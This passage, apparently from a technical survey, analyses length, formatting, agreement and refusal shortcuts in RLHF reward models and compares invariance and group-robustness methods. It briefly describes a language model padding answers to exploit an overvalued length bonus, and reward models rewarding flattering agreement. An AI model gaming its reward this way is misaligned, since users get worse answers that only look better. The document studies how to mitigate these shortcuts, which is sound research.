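Annotators also differ in how carefully they work. Suppose both pools want the better response, but pool A picks the wrong one in 10 percent of its pairs and pool B in 30 percent. Suppose the reward model always recognizes the better response and only has to learn how large a quality bonus to give it. The best bonus is 2.20 for pool A and 0.85 for pool B. Standard training on both pools gives 1.39.

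The penalty cannot be used to distinguish this case from the length example. At the standard quality bonus, the averages of m · σ(−m) in the two pools are +0.139 and −0.139. Once these are squared, the penalty on quality is almost 12 times the penalty on length, although the pools differ by 20 percentage points in both cases. A large λ would remove the quality bonus too.

Arjovsky and colleagues allow the noise to vary between environments as long as the expected label, given its true causes, stays the same. Measurement error in regression can meet this condition because positive and negative errors cancel, but flipped preference labels violate it because they move the probability of choosing the better response toward 50 percent. Letting each pool have its own scale for the margins would correct for the difference in noise, but it would also disable IRMv1, which checks only the scale. The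 length bonus of 0.85 could then apply in full in pool A and be multiplied by zero in pool B.

### Risk extrapolation

A simpler alternative compares the losses themselves. Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, add a penalty on their variance:

minimize Σ R_e + β · Var(R_1, …, R_n).

At the standard length bonus, pool A has a loss of 0.63 and pool B a loss of 0.71. The losses are equal only when the bonus is zero, so a large β also removes the shortcut. It would remove the quality bonus in the noise example too, because the losses there are also unequal, at 0.36 and 0.64. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish inherent noise from a poor fit. Their method did badly on regression tasks where noise varied between environments, while invariant risk minimization succeeded. With flipped preference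 labels, invariant risk minimization loses that advantage.

Risk extrapolation also penalizes differences in difficulty. Suppose the true margin is 2 for every coding pair and 0.5 for every chat pair. A perfect reward model would have a loss of 0.37 on coding and 0.66 on chat, because people's choices between two similar chat answers are harder to predict. IRMv1 would not penalize this model, since its margins have the right scale in both domains. Risk extrapolation would push the losses together, possibly by making the model worse at coding.

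Risk extrapolation's sensitivity to the mix of examples is sometimes an advantage. When Krueger and colleagues varied the balance of classes, digits or colors between environments in an image task, risk extrapolation did better than invariant risk minimization in every case.

### Results on image classifiers

Arjovsky and colleagues used a version of Colored MNIST with two classes, low digits and high digits, which differs from the version Nam and colleagues used. They flipped a quarter of the labels at random and colored the digits so that color agreed with the label in 80 percent of images in one training environment and 90 percent in the other. In the test environment, color agreed with the label in only 10 percent of images. Test accuracy was 17.1 percent for standard training, 66.9 percent for invariant risk minimization, and 73.0 percent for a network that received only grayscale images.

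However, Arjovsky and colleagues had used the test environment to choose the settings for their method. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) examined how much this matters. They trained 45,900 networks to compare nine methods on seven image datasets, including Colored MNIST, each time holding out one environment for testing. They chose the settings in three ways:

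| Data used to choose settings | Colored MNIST, standard training | Colored MNIST, invariant risk minimization | Seven-dataset average, standard training | Seven-dataset average, invariant risk minimization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out images from the training environments | 52.0% | 51.8% | 67.0% | 66.0% |
| Each training environment in turn, left out of training | 34.2% | 36.3% | 63.8% | 62.9% |
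| Images from the test environment | 58.5% | 70.2% | 68.9% | 69.2% |

Only the last row has a large gain on Colored MNIST, and its average gain is just 0.3 points. Just-train-twice similarly lost most of its advantage without group labels for validation. A reward-model developer has no sample of the answers that a future language model will write, and the first two rows are closer to that situation. *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (2022) reports averages of 63.3 percent for standard training, 61.6 for invariant risk minimization and 60.9 for Group DRO over five of these datasets, excluding the two MNIST ones.

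These comparisons are weak evidence about length in reward models, because they concern image classifiers and most of the datasets were not built around a single shortcut. They do show that having several environments does not guarantee that the method improves results.

### Why the method can fail

The number of environments is part of the explanation. Suppose one pool of annotators likes length more and the other likes bullet points more. A suitable mixture of the two features can then predict the winner equally well in both pools, which satisfies the constraint. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, prove the general result for a linear model. If the features that vary between environments have d dimensions, the method needs more than d environments. With d or fewer, the solution with the lowest loss relies on the varying features.

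Six environments would be enough if only the five features that Bharadwaj and colleagues studied varied and one number described each. MultiPref's 227 annotators, treated as environments, exceed that number, but the theorem assumes unlimited data from each environment, and the annotators made about 40,000 judgments in total, or roughly 180 each.

For nonlinear models, extra environments do not help in the same way. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a network that has a tiny penalty and matches the ideal invariant predictor on nearly all the training data. In environments far enough from the training ones, it behaves like a network trained in the standard way, and its accuracy can be close to zero if the misleading correlation is reversed there. They prove that such a solution exists, but not how often ordinary training would find it.

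IRMv1 has a further weakness because it tests only one number per environment. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, reduced Colored MNIST to two bits, one for the digit and one for the color. The digit was right 90 percent of the time in both environments, while the color was right 80 percent of the time in one and 75 percent in the other. They calculated the squared loss after reversing the link with color:

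| Predictor | Loss on the test environment |
|---|---|
| Exact invariant risk minimization | 0.18 |
| Standard training | 0.28 |
| IRMv1 as λ goes to infinity | 0.38 |
| Always predicting zero | 0.50 |

The limiting IRMv1 solution relied on color more than the solution from standard training did. It satisfied the scale test in both environments, and adding more environments with a similarly strong link between color and label did not change it. Kamath and colleagues found a similar failure with the logistic loss, which has the same form as the Bradley-Terry loss. In experiments with real networks and this example's two training environments, IRMv1 performed about as well as standard training, so the full failure did not appear in practice.

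Sampling error can also make the exact constraint rule out useful features. Two pools that both choose the longer response 70 percent of the time in the long run may choose it in 69 and 71 percent of the pairs that a developer collects. The constraint would then rule out length, and the same kind of difference would make it rule out a real sign of quality. When Kamath and colleagues shifted the probabilities in three environments by half a percentage point or less, the limiting IRMv1 solution changed from a useful predictor to one that always predicted zero.

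*The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) reports that one implementation of IRMv1 ended training with a loss of 0.69 on both training and test data in two variants of Colored MNIST. That is the loss at a margin of zero. A reward model in this state would have no length bias, but it would be useless because it would give both responses in every pair the same reward.

### Candidate environments in preference data

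To be useful, environments must differ in how well the shortcut predicts the winner, while quality predicts it equally well in all of them. They also need similar amounts of label noise. Splitting the pairs at random fails because, as Arjovsky and colleagues point out, both halves then follow the same distribution. Splitting them by an arbitrary variable can create differences, but it can also create new correlations and disturb the relationship between quality and the winner, which should stay constant.

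Developers could easily define environments by prompt domain, treating chat as one environment and code as another. But a reward model reads the prompt and can recognize the domain. If the longer response wins 70 percent of the time in chat and 50 percent in code, the model can learn a length bonus of 0.85 for chat prompts and zero for code prompts. The scale is then right in both environments and the penalty is zero, but the model still rewards padding in chat. The invariance condition compares only feature values that occur in both environments. Kamath and colleagues cite an argument by Ahuja and colleagues that the method can outperform standard training only if the environments overlap substantially.

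Source datasets differ more. The longer response won more often in RLCD than in WebGPT, so the link between length and preference does vary. But WebGPT's preferences come from people and RLCD's are synthetic, so the amount of label noise and the meaning of "better" probably vary too. The text also often reveals which dataset a pair came from.

Collection waves could be cleaner environments if the annotators and their instructions stayed the same while the language model that wrote the responses changed. A later model might write long answers whether or not they were good, which would weaken the link between length and winning. However, Verhoeven and colleagues found that reward models respond strongly to which language model wrote a response, so a reward model may be able to identify which wave a response came from.

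Annotators avoid this problem in one respect, because the text of a pair need not reveal who judged it, but whether it does depends on how the developer assigned the prompts. In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) analyze preference data using causal inference. They treat a prompt and its two responses as the treatment and the person's choice as the outcome. The dataset records each person's choices only for the pairs that person received. Learning what people would choose for other pairs requires assuming, among other things, that no hidden factor influences both which pairs people receive and which responses they prefer.

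This assumption often fails when users write their own prompts. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask more specialized questions and so receive answers full of technical terms. Experts are also more inclined to like such answers, so their expertise affects both the pairs they judge and the choices they make. If a developer treated experts and other users as two environments, jargon would predict the winner in one and perhaps not in the other. Invariant risk minimization would then treat jargon as a shortcut, even though the experts want it.

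Assigning prompts at random removes this source of confounding, but experts may still prefer different answers than other people do. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend estimating preferences for each kind of user, which keeps the differences that an invariance penalty would discard. The two approaches conflict most over length, the most common cause of disagreement among annotators in Zhang and colleagues' samples. Treating annotators as environments may therefore be the best available way to show that the value of length varies, but this variation does not establish that length is spurious.

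The value of length may also depend on the task. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest that the ideal summary is more concise than the ideal piece of creative writing. A model can capture this difference only if it can use length differently in the two domains, which also allows it to keep a domain-specific shortcut. They also warn about features that nearly always occur together. For example, complete answers are rarely succinct, so a dataset may contain too few answers that are both to separate the value of the two features, no matter how the data is divided.

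### Inferring the environments

*Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, 2021) proposes a procedure for dividing data into environments when no suitable division is available. According to the summary in *Improving Generalization of Alignment with Human Preferences through Group Invariant Learning* (Zheng, Shen and colleagues, 2023), the procedure first trains a reference model on all the data. A second model then divides the examples into the groups that violate the invariance condition most strongly, and these groups serve as the environments for invariant training.

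With the IRMv1 penalty, the program would search for two groups, one where the reference model's margins are too small and one where they are too large. Suppose the reference model has learned only the length bonus of 0.41. Each of the 600 aligned pairs contributes +0.16 to the average of m · σ(−m), and each of the 400 conflicting pairs contributes −0.24. Mixing the two kinds brings the averages closer to zero, so the strongest violation comes from putting all the aligned pairs in one environment and all the conflicting pairs in the other, which recovers the group labels.

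**These groups would suit Group DRO better than invariant risk minimization.** In the earlier example with 20 percent wrong labels, the annotators chose the better response in 533 of the 600 aligned pairs and 267 of the 400 conflicting ones. Quality therefore predicts the winner 89 percent of the time in one inferred environment and 67 percent in the other, so an invariance penalty would weaken the quality bonus along with the length bonus. The original errors were equally common for every kind of pair, but the program used the labels to sort the pairs, which concentrated the wrong labels among the conflicting ones.

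The reference model has to be as limited as the identification model in just-train-twice. If it judged quality perfectly, the program would put the 800 correctly labelled pairs in one environment and the 200 mislabelled pairs in the other. Quality would always predict the winner in the first environment and never in the second, so the penalty would discard the feature the reward model most needs. The next section also discusses a proof that data alone cannot determine the right environments.

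### Group invariance during reinforcement learning

Zheng and colleagues brought inferred groups into RLHF, but they trained the reward model in the standard way and changed how the language model learns from it. Their groups are subsets of the language model's answers. In PRISM, a reward-model method by Ye and colleagues that is unrelated to the PRISM dataset, "group" means a set of transformations.

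Zheng and colleagues used PPO, which trains a second network, the critic, to predict the rewards that an answer will earn. They added a classifier to the critic that gives each answer a probability of belonging to one of two groups. Training alternates between two steps:

1. The classifier changes the groups to increase the variance between their average returns, where the return is the total reward that an answer earns.
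2. The language model learns to increase the average return while reducing that variance.

The penalty resembles risk extrapolation but uses returns instead of losses. Zheng and colleagues also made the KL penalty adaptive. It penalizes departures from the original model more strongly for answers that probably belong to the better-performing group, which leaves the policy freer to change on answers from the weaker group.

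They trained Llama 2 models with seven billion parameters on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and on summaries of Reddit posts. Human judges compared the results with those of ordinary PPO with a KL penalty. On harmlessness, the new method won 38.7 percent of the comparisons and lost 25.8 percent. On helpfulness it won 28.5 percent and lost 10.8 percent, and on summaries it won 37.1 percent and lost 20.2 percent. The remaining comparisons were ties. Against DPO, it was nearly level on harmlessness. It won 30.5 percent and lost 26.5 percent according to the human judges, and won 29.6 percent and lost 29.5 percent according to GPT-4.

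The most relevant comparison is with Group DRO and a variant of just-train-twice. Zheng and colleagues gave both methods their inferred groups, then had GPT-4 compare each one with PPO plus a KL penalty. The table also includes their own method with a fixed KL penalty. A method's lead is its percentage of wins minus its percentage of losses:

| Method | Harmlessness: wins | Ties | Losses | Lead on harmlessness | Lead on helpfulness | Lead on summaries |
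|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues' full method | 40.4% | 33.7% | 25.9% | 14.5 | 22.8 | 16.4 |
| The same with a fixed KL penalty | 35.2% | 36.3% | 28.5% | 6.7 | 15.4 | 8.4 |
| Group DRO variant | 31.0% | 47.3% | 21.7% | 9.3 | 7.3 | 3.1 |
| Just-train-twice variant | 32.1% | 47.8% | 20.1% | 12.0 | 12.8 | 4.7 |

On harmlessness, the full method's lead was only slightly larger than the just-train-twice variant's (14.5 against 12.0 points), because it both won and lost more often. Its advantage was larger on helpfulness and summaries. With a fixed KL penalty, its lead on harmlessness fell below those of both variants, but Zheng and colleagues built the variants into the same framework, so the variants may have kept the adaptive penalty.

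The just-train-twice variant adds a small bonus, weighted by 0.01, for the average return of whichever inferred group is doing worst. It lacks the original method's identification model, error set and second training run, so the result is not evidence about upweighting misranked preference pairs.

The evidence for invariance itself is also mixed. The best weight on the variance penalty was 0.01, the smallest that Zheng and colleagues tried. At a weight of 1, the method lost to ordinary PPO more often than it won on both harmlessness and summaries. Increasing the number of groups from two to ten raised the lead on harmlessness from 14.5 to 31.4 points but lowered it on summaries from 16.4 to 7.3.

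Comparing returns between groups has another difficulty. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that under the Bradley-Terry model, adding any amount that depends only on the prompt to both responses' rewards leaves every preference probability unchanged. Preference data therefore cannot determine whether an answer to one prompt deserves a higher reward than an answer to another. If the classifier sorts answers partly by prompt, the gap in returns between two groups may reflect these arbitrary amounts instead of how well the language model is doing.

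Even if the groups were meaningful, the reward model would keep its shortcuts. If it overvalues length, a language model can raise the return of the weaker group by padding those answers, which both reduces the variance and increases the average reward. Human and GPT-4 judges preferred the method's answers overall, so it may be a useful change to PPO, but it does not make the reward model better at ranking a good short answer above a padded one.

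## Whether preference data can reveal which feature is the shortcut

Just-train-twice and environment inference both start from the preference pairs and a model trained on them. If that model has learned the shortcut, these methods can find the pairs where the shortcut misleads, but if it has learned quality instead, the same steps suppress quality. The pairs alone may not be enough to tell which of the two the model has learned, because different accounts of what makes an answer good can fit exactly the same choices.

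### Two worlds with the same pairs

Suppose annotators judge 1,000 pairs of responses. The two responses in each pair differ in how detailed they are and in how much they agree with the user's stated opinion.

| | Pairs | Choices |
|---|---|---|
| One response is both more detailed and more agreeable | 600 | That response wins 510, the other 90 |
| One response is more detailed, the other more agreeable | 400 | The detailed one wins 240, the agreeable one 160 |

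A Bradley-Terry model fits these choices exactly with a bonus of 1.07 for detail and 0.66 for agreement. Two situations could have produced the same choices. In the first, detail makes answers better and agreement merely flatters people. In the second, the users are experts who are usually right, so agreeing with them makes answers better, while the detail is padding that impresses annotators.

The argument against label-free methods needs three premises:

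1. The method receives only the prompts, the responses and the choices.
2. Both worlds produce these data with the same probabilities.
3. In the 400 pairs where the features point to different responses, the better response in one world is the worse response in the other.

If a method's reward model ranks a fraction p of those 400 pairs correctly in the first world, it ranks 1 − p correctly in the second. So no method can guarantee more than 50 percent accuracy in both. Even a million training pairs would not help, because their labels would be the same in both worlds. Choosing the stronger predictor would not help either, because detail is the stronger predictor in both.

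Rejecting the second world as implausible may be reasonable, but it relies on knowledge from outside the pairs. For example, the automated search in *UNMASK* found that apologetic refusals predict the label with a precision of 1.00 on the safety prompts of RewardBench 2. Refusing is right when the request is dangerous and wrong when it is harmless, so someone has to read the prompts to know whether the reward should depend on refusal.

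The problem is easier if annotators respond only to quality, because length then has no influence on their choice once quality is known. In the earlier example with 20 percent random errors, the better response wins 80 percent of the time whether it is longer or shorter. But checking this requires knowing which response is better in each pair, which is what the reward model is supposed to learn. Lamparth and colleagues also note that many reward functions explain the same preferences, whatever the sample size, and that preferences alone cannot fully separate causal from spurious features.

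### An impossibility proof and its conditions

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, prove a general version for data that mix several environments without recording which example came from which. Their example has a binary label and two binary features. The first feature matches the label in 75 percent of cases and the second in 85 percent. Two processes can generate the same mixture:

- The first feature determines the label with 75 percent reliability everywhere. The second matches the label 80 percent of the time in one environment and 90 percent in the other.
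- The second feature determines the label with 85 percent reliability everywhere. The first matches the label 80 percent of the time in one environment and 70 percent in the other.

When the environments are mixed in equal parts, both features match the label in 63.75 percent of cases under either process, and every other combination of matches and mismatches is also equally frequent under the two processes. By the general theorem, for any such mixture in which the spurious features are related to the label, there is another process with the same distribution but a different set of invariant features, which includes at least one that was spurious in the original process.

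Lin and colleagues tested this on two mirrored versions of Colored MNIST. Digit shape determines the label in one and color determines it in the other. Test accuracies were:

| Method | Environment labels | Shape is the true feature | Color is the true feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on the true feature alone | Not needed | 72.1% | 85.0% |
| Standard training | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Learning from Failure | No | 21.2% | 74.2% |
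| Environment inference | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| Invariant risk minimization | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

Every method without environment labels failed on at least one version. Environment inference works on the usual version and fails on the other, in both cases because its reference model learns color first.

In the construction, the spurious feature depends on the label, as when a researcher colors a digit after labelling it. This fits human preference data poorly, because the responses exist before anyone chooses between them. The stray chat marker in the Skywork data may be an exception, since it appeared only in rejected responses. The example of detail and agreement is closer to ordinary human choices, and it doesn't require the spurious feature to depend on the label.

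Lin and colleagues also prove when extra information Z, such as the time or place of collection, makes the invariant features identifiable. Their method learns a function ρ that sorts examples into environments using only Z, then penalizes features whose link with the label varies between those environments. Let H(Y | X) be the uncertainty about the label Y that remains once X is known, measured as the lowest achievable average loss. The two conditions are:

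1. H(Y | X_v, ρ(Z)) = H(Y | X_v) for every ρ. Once the invariant features X_v are known, Z adds nothing about the label.
2. For each spurious feature X_s, some ρ makes H(Y | X_s, ρ(Z)) smaller than H(Y | X_s) by at least a fixed amount. Z must reveal that the feature's link with the label varies.

The conditions are sufficient under some further assumptions, such as a flexible enough network. They are also necessary for this method. If the first is violated, the method discards an invariant feature, and if the second is violated, it keeps a spurious one. A corollary is that environments computed from the training examples and their labels violate the first condition. Lin and colleagues name environment inference as an example.

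Side information can help even when it doesn't identify the shortcut. Lin and colleagues trained models to recognize smiling in CelebA photographs, using a training set in which smiling was correlated with gender. Standard training reached a worst-case test accuracy of 47.6 percent. Their method used annotations of other attributes, such as youth, eyeglasses and blond hair, and reached 63.5 percent with four attributes and 67.3 percent with seven. Invariant risk minimization with gender labels reached 75.0 percent. In a satellite-image task, location worked better as side information than climate did (66.1 against 62.5 percent). Lin and colleagues attribute this to climate being informative about the land type itself.

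**Annotator identity is doubtful side information by this standard.** Z must not directly cause the label, and annotators' choices become the labels. In the previous section, one pair of annotator pools chose the longer response 70 and 50 percent of the time. Once length is known, knowing the pool reduces uncertainty about the label by a further 0.030 bits per response pair, which satisfies the second condition. The other two pools chose the worse response 10 and 30 percent of the time. Once quality is known, knowing the pool reduces uncertainty about the label by a further 0.047 bits, which violates the first condition. Collection waves that differ only in which language model wrote the responses come closer to meeting both conditions.

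### What unlimited data would teach

The impossibility result concerns what any method could infer. In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) study what ordinary preference training learns as the data grow without limit. They analyze DPO with a log-linear model, whose score is a weighted sum of fixed features. The same mathematics applies to a linear reward model whose weights all start at zero.

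For each pair, let Δφ be the features of the chosen response minus those of the rejected one. It has a causal part c, which determines quality, and a spurious part s. The theorem uses two averages over the training data:

- μ = E[Δφ], with parts μ_c and μ_s, is how much more of each feature the chosen response has on average.
- Σ = E[Δφ Δφᵀ], with blocks Σ_cc, Σ_ss and Σ_cs, measures how strongly the features vary and vary together.

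If all margins are small, the loss is nearly quadratic, and the learned change in the weights, θ, satisfies Σθ = (2/β)μ, where β is DPO's penalty strength (1 for a reward model). With one causal and one spurious feature, the spurious weight is

θ_s = (2/β) · (Σ_cc μ_s − Σ_cs μ_c) / (Σ_cc Σ_ss − Σ_cs²).

The μ_s term is mean bias. If chosen responses are longer on average, training rewards length even when length is unrelated to quality. The Σ_cs term is correlation leakage. If longer responses also tend to be better, training puts some of the weight meant for quality on length, even when long and short responses are preferred equally often. By the theorem, θ_s is "generically" nonzero if either μ_s or Σ_cs is nonzero.

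The word "generically" excludes cases in which the two terms cancel exactly, including an important one. The theorem lets μ and Σ vary freely, but the way people choose makes μ depend on Σ. If choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula and depend only on the causal features, then μ equals (β/2)Σθ† for small margins, where θ† holds the true weights, with zeros for the spurious features. Solving for θ gives θ†, so the shortcut gets no weight. The same is true for larger margins, by the standard result that logistic regression recovers the true weights when the model has the right form.

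The 1,000 pairs with 20 percent random errors make this concrete. Let each feature be +1 if it favors the chosen response and −1 if it favors the rejected one. The table gives the length weight from the formula at β = 1 and from minimizing the Bradley-Terry loss exactly:

| Data | μ_c | μ_s | Σ_cs | Formula | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs, quality measured perfectly | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
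| The same, with conflicting pairs weighted by 1.5 | 0.56 | 0 | 0.22 | −0.26 | −0.41 |
| Original pairs, quality feature wrong in 20% of pairs | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.20 | +0.27 | +0.30 |
| Length favored but unrelated to quality | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0 | +0.40 | +0.67 |

In the first row, mean bias and leakage cancel. The second row has only leakage, which produces the length penalty seen earlier when just-train-twice balanced the pairs. The last row has only mean bias, which here means that length influences the annotators.

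The third row is the realistic case for a reward model. The annotators judge only quality, but the model recognizes quality imperfectly and uses length to fill in some of the missing information. More pairs of the same kind leave the bonus at 0.30 unless they also help the model recognize quality. "Correctly labelled" data are therefore not enough to remove a shortcut when the model recognizes quality imperfectly, though preference training does not have this problem in every case.

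A shortcut does harm when its relation to quality changes after training. Moya and colleagues split the resulting loss of performance into an estimation error, which shrinks with more data, and a shift error, which does not. They checked this by training a small neural network on artificial preferences, with a hidden number representing quality. The network received a scrambled mixture of ten causal features, ten spurious ones and one strong shortcut. Its accuracy was about 70 points higher when the spurious features agreed with quality than when they opposed it. With the correlation reversed, accuracy stayed near 25 percent, well below chance, as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs.

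The plateau is clear, but the design made the shortcut unusually predictive. Its noise scale was 0.15, compared with 1.0 for the causal features, so in training it tracked quality far more precisely than they did. Length is a much weaker guide to quality in real preference data. The result was milder for a language model trained with DPO on synthetic hotel comparisons. Its accuracy was 92 percent on similar data, 74 percent when spurious details such as lobby size were unrelated to quality, and 64 percent when their correlation with quality was reversed. Moya and colleagues improved both reversed-correlation results by adding ties, which are pairs of about equally good options with random labels.

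### Whether the shortcut is easier to learn

Defenders of just-train-twice have a good reply to the two-worlds argument, which is that the method relies on the assumption that a network learns the shortcut first, as well as on the pairs. Lin and colleagues accept that assumptions of this kind explain why existing methods succeed, but warn that they may not always hold.

Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, tested the assumption. They trained small networks on strings of +1s and −1s in which one function of the string determined the label and a simpler, spurious function agreed with it 90 percent of the time. With parity functions, which multiply several entries together, the spurious function was much simpler than the true one. The network learned it first, and just-train-twice found most of the minority examples. With "staircase" functions, which a network can learn one step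 at a time, the network learned both features together. The overlap between the inferred and true minority groups, measured as the number of examples in both groups divided by the number in either, never reached 0.5, and upweighting the inferred group did not improve worst-group accuracy. A harder image dataset gave the same result. They conclude that the usual benchmarks favor these methods because the shortcuts in those benchmarks are much simpler than the true features.

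Preference data also differ from those benchmarks in that their shortcuts are weakly correlated with the label. *Complexity Matters* calculates how much a shortcut that a network has already learned slows the learning of the true feature. If the shortcut agrees with the label in a fraction λ of cases, the gradient toward the true feature is multiplied by 4λ(1 − λ). This factor is 0.19 at 95 percent agreement, which is roughly the figure for Waterbirds. At 60 percent agreement it is 0.96, so a length shortcut would hardly slow the learning of quality.

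*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives a condition for a simplified network to learn the shortcut first, β_s(2α − 1) > β_c, where β_s and β_c are the strengths of the spurious and true features in the input and α reflects how often the shortcut agrees with the label. At 95 percent agreement, the shortcut needs to be only 1.1 times as strong as the true feature, but at 60 percent it must be five times as strong. Length may well meet this condition, because a network can detect it far more easily than correctness. The optimizer matters too. In an image experiment with a spurious pixel, *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) found that the optimizer that did better at low pixel intensity did worse at high intensity.

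A shortcut that is hard to learn may still do harm. *Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023) found that an image classifier learned a spurious feature when it was easier than the true one, but not when it was harder, and argues that only the easier kind is harmful. If so, the harmful shortcuts would be exactly the ones just-train-twice can handle. But *Complexity Matters* found that even spurious features almost as complex as the true one slowed learning of the true feature. In preference data, the labels themselves can also reward the wrong feature. If annotators regularly choose a persuasive answer with a subtle mistake, a reward model has to learn persuasiveness to fit their choices, however difficult it is to learn.

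More data can also change which feature a network uses. Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a trade-off between the bits needed to describe a rule and the bits it saves in describing the labels. In the 1,000-pair example, a length rule saves about 0.03 bits per pair and a perfect quality rule 0.28. If the quality rule took 10,000 more bits to describe, it would give a shorter total description after about 40,000 pairs. This is compatible with the plateau Moya and colleagues found, where extra data did not make the causal features less noisy. A large pretrained language model may already represent much of what makes an answer correct, which would reduce the bits needed to describe the quality rule and make the early phase of pure length preference short or absent.

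### What reward models learn first

Singhal and colleagues' analysis of training is limited evidence on this question because it doesn't show whether reward models learned length before anything else. They averaged each pair's margin over several epochs, leaving out the first epoch to reduce noise. The averages show that the models are most confident where length predicts the choice. Their finished models had also learned more than length. On Stack, a reward model was right on 70 percent of test pairs, compared with 59.6 percent for always choosing the longer response. On WebGPT, the figures were 61.5 and 55.7 percent.

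The clearest sign that a model can learn the shortcut after the intended feature comes from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), in which OpenAI researchers trained strong models on labels from weaker ones. In reward modeling with ChatGPT preference data, accuracy against the true labels peaked and then fell during training, sometimes within a single epoch, as the strong model began to imitate the weak model's mistakes. Where the difference between the models was large, stopping at the best point gave about a 15 percent increase in the share of the performance gap that the strong model recovered.

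The strong models apparently learned much of the intended preference before they learned the systematic errors in their labels. If an identification model does the same, stopping its training early concentrates the annotators' mistakes in the error set, the case where just-train-twice does the most harm. The labels in that experiment came from a weaker model instead of people, so the result is only an analogy for human error.

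The evidence makes it plausible that length and formatting are easier to learn than quality, at least for a small or deliberately limited identification model. The same assumption is much less certain for sycophancy and persuasive mistakes. Neither Singhal and colleagues nor *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* tracked length and quality separately from the start of training. A developer could easily do this by testing checkpoints from the first epoch on RM-Bench's Normal and Hard splits. An early checkpoint that does well on both splits would be a poor identification model for length.

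### What side information can rule out

Each kind of side information removes some of the worlds that fit the preference pairs. In the example of detail and agreement, they would help as follows:

| Side information | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| An assumption that the shortcut is easier to learn | Worlds in which the feature learned first is quality | Shortcuts as difficult as quality |
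| Which language model wrote each response, with annotators and instructions unchanged | That a feature whose link with the choice varies between writers is the invariant one | Shortcuts that all the writers share |
| Annotator identity | That everyone values agreement equally | Whether those who value it are right to |
| Edited responses, judged again by people | That people chose detailed answers only for something that came with the detail | Whether the detail is useful or merely impressive |
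| Answers checked by tests or experts | That the agreeable answer is correct when the check shows otherwise | Qualities the check does not cover, such as tone |
| A developer's decision that agreement should not count | The world in which agreement is quality | Any shortcut nobody has named |

Annotator identity and edited responses provide evidence about why people prefer one response to another. This evidence can show which feature is the shortcut only if someone also judges which of those reasons a reward model should follow. Answers checked for correctness come closest to supplying that judgment as data, but they exist mainly for mathematics, code and factual questions, where a developer can often reward correctness directly.

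## Shortcut features that are partly valid

The case for group-robustness methods also depends on the shortcut carrying no useful information about quality. This is true by design of the background in Waterbirds, but not of most features that reward models overuse. Agreeing with a user, for example, is correct when the user is right. Removing such a feature completely removes information about quality along with the bias. The amount lost depends on how the feature and quality are connected.

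### Four ways a feature can relate to quality

A shortcut feature may be irrelevant to response quality. For example, a stray chat marker in part of the Skywork data appeared only in rejected responses, but deleting it would not have improved any of them.

A feature may cause quality. A recipe that leaves out the oven temperature is worse for it, and adding the temperature makes it better.

A feature may correlate with quality without contributing to it. Detailed answers tend to be long, but adding words without detail does not improve an answer. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, give the example of tidal range and the brightness of the night, which vary together because both depend on the phase of the moon. Changing the tide would not brighten the night, so statisticians call the correlation spurious, yet a model could predict tides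 from moonlight fairly well. Length can similarly help predict quality until a language model starts adding words to raise its reward.

Finally, a feature may be valid on some prompts only, as refusal is.

*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) formalizes part of this distinction with two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that an example's label would change if the feature changed. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example with a different label would produce the label in question. In a film review, the director's name scores low on both. When the task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, the word "not" is often necessary but rarely sufficient. Refusal is similar for a reward model. Replacing the refusal of a dangerous request with a compliant answer makes the response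 bad, but most prompts do not call for a refusal.

Joshi and colleagues define a feature's spuriousness as one minus its probability of sufficiency, and they admit that this arguably makes every feature of language spurious. Lamparth and colleagues' definition errs in the other direction, because any real link between length and quality can make length count as relevant, no matter how much a reward model overuses it. They call their two-way split conservative for this reason.

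### Length, formatting, agreement, refusal and confidence

The same feature can fall under several of these cases, depending on the prompt and the answer:

| Feature | Where it is a sign of quality | Where it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Length | The user wants a long text, or the extra words carry needed detail | Padding and repetition |
| Formatting | Steps to follow, items to compare | A one-line answer, or an argument that needs connected prose |
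| Agreement with the user | The user is right | The user is wrong |
| Refusal | The request is dangerous | The request only sounds dangerous |
| Expressed confidence | The answer is correct and well supported | The answer is wrong or a guess |

Length is mostly just correlated with quality, but it is part of what the user wants when the prompt asks for a thousand-word essay. Formatting can improve an answer directly, but only on some prompts. A reward model has to interpret the request to score a refusal correctly. Agreement and confidence are harder to score because the model also has to determine whether the user's claim (for agreement) or the answer (for confidence) is true.

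*Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee, 2026) proposes that a preference for the longer response is acceptable if its content is better, and is length bias if its content is the same or worse. It also treats a preference for the shorter of two responses with equal content as implausible. That seems wrong when the user asked for a brief answer, because brevity is then part of the quality.

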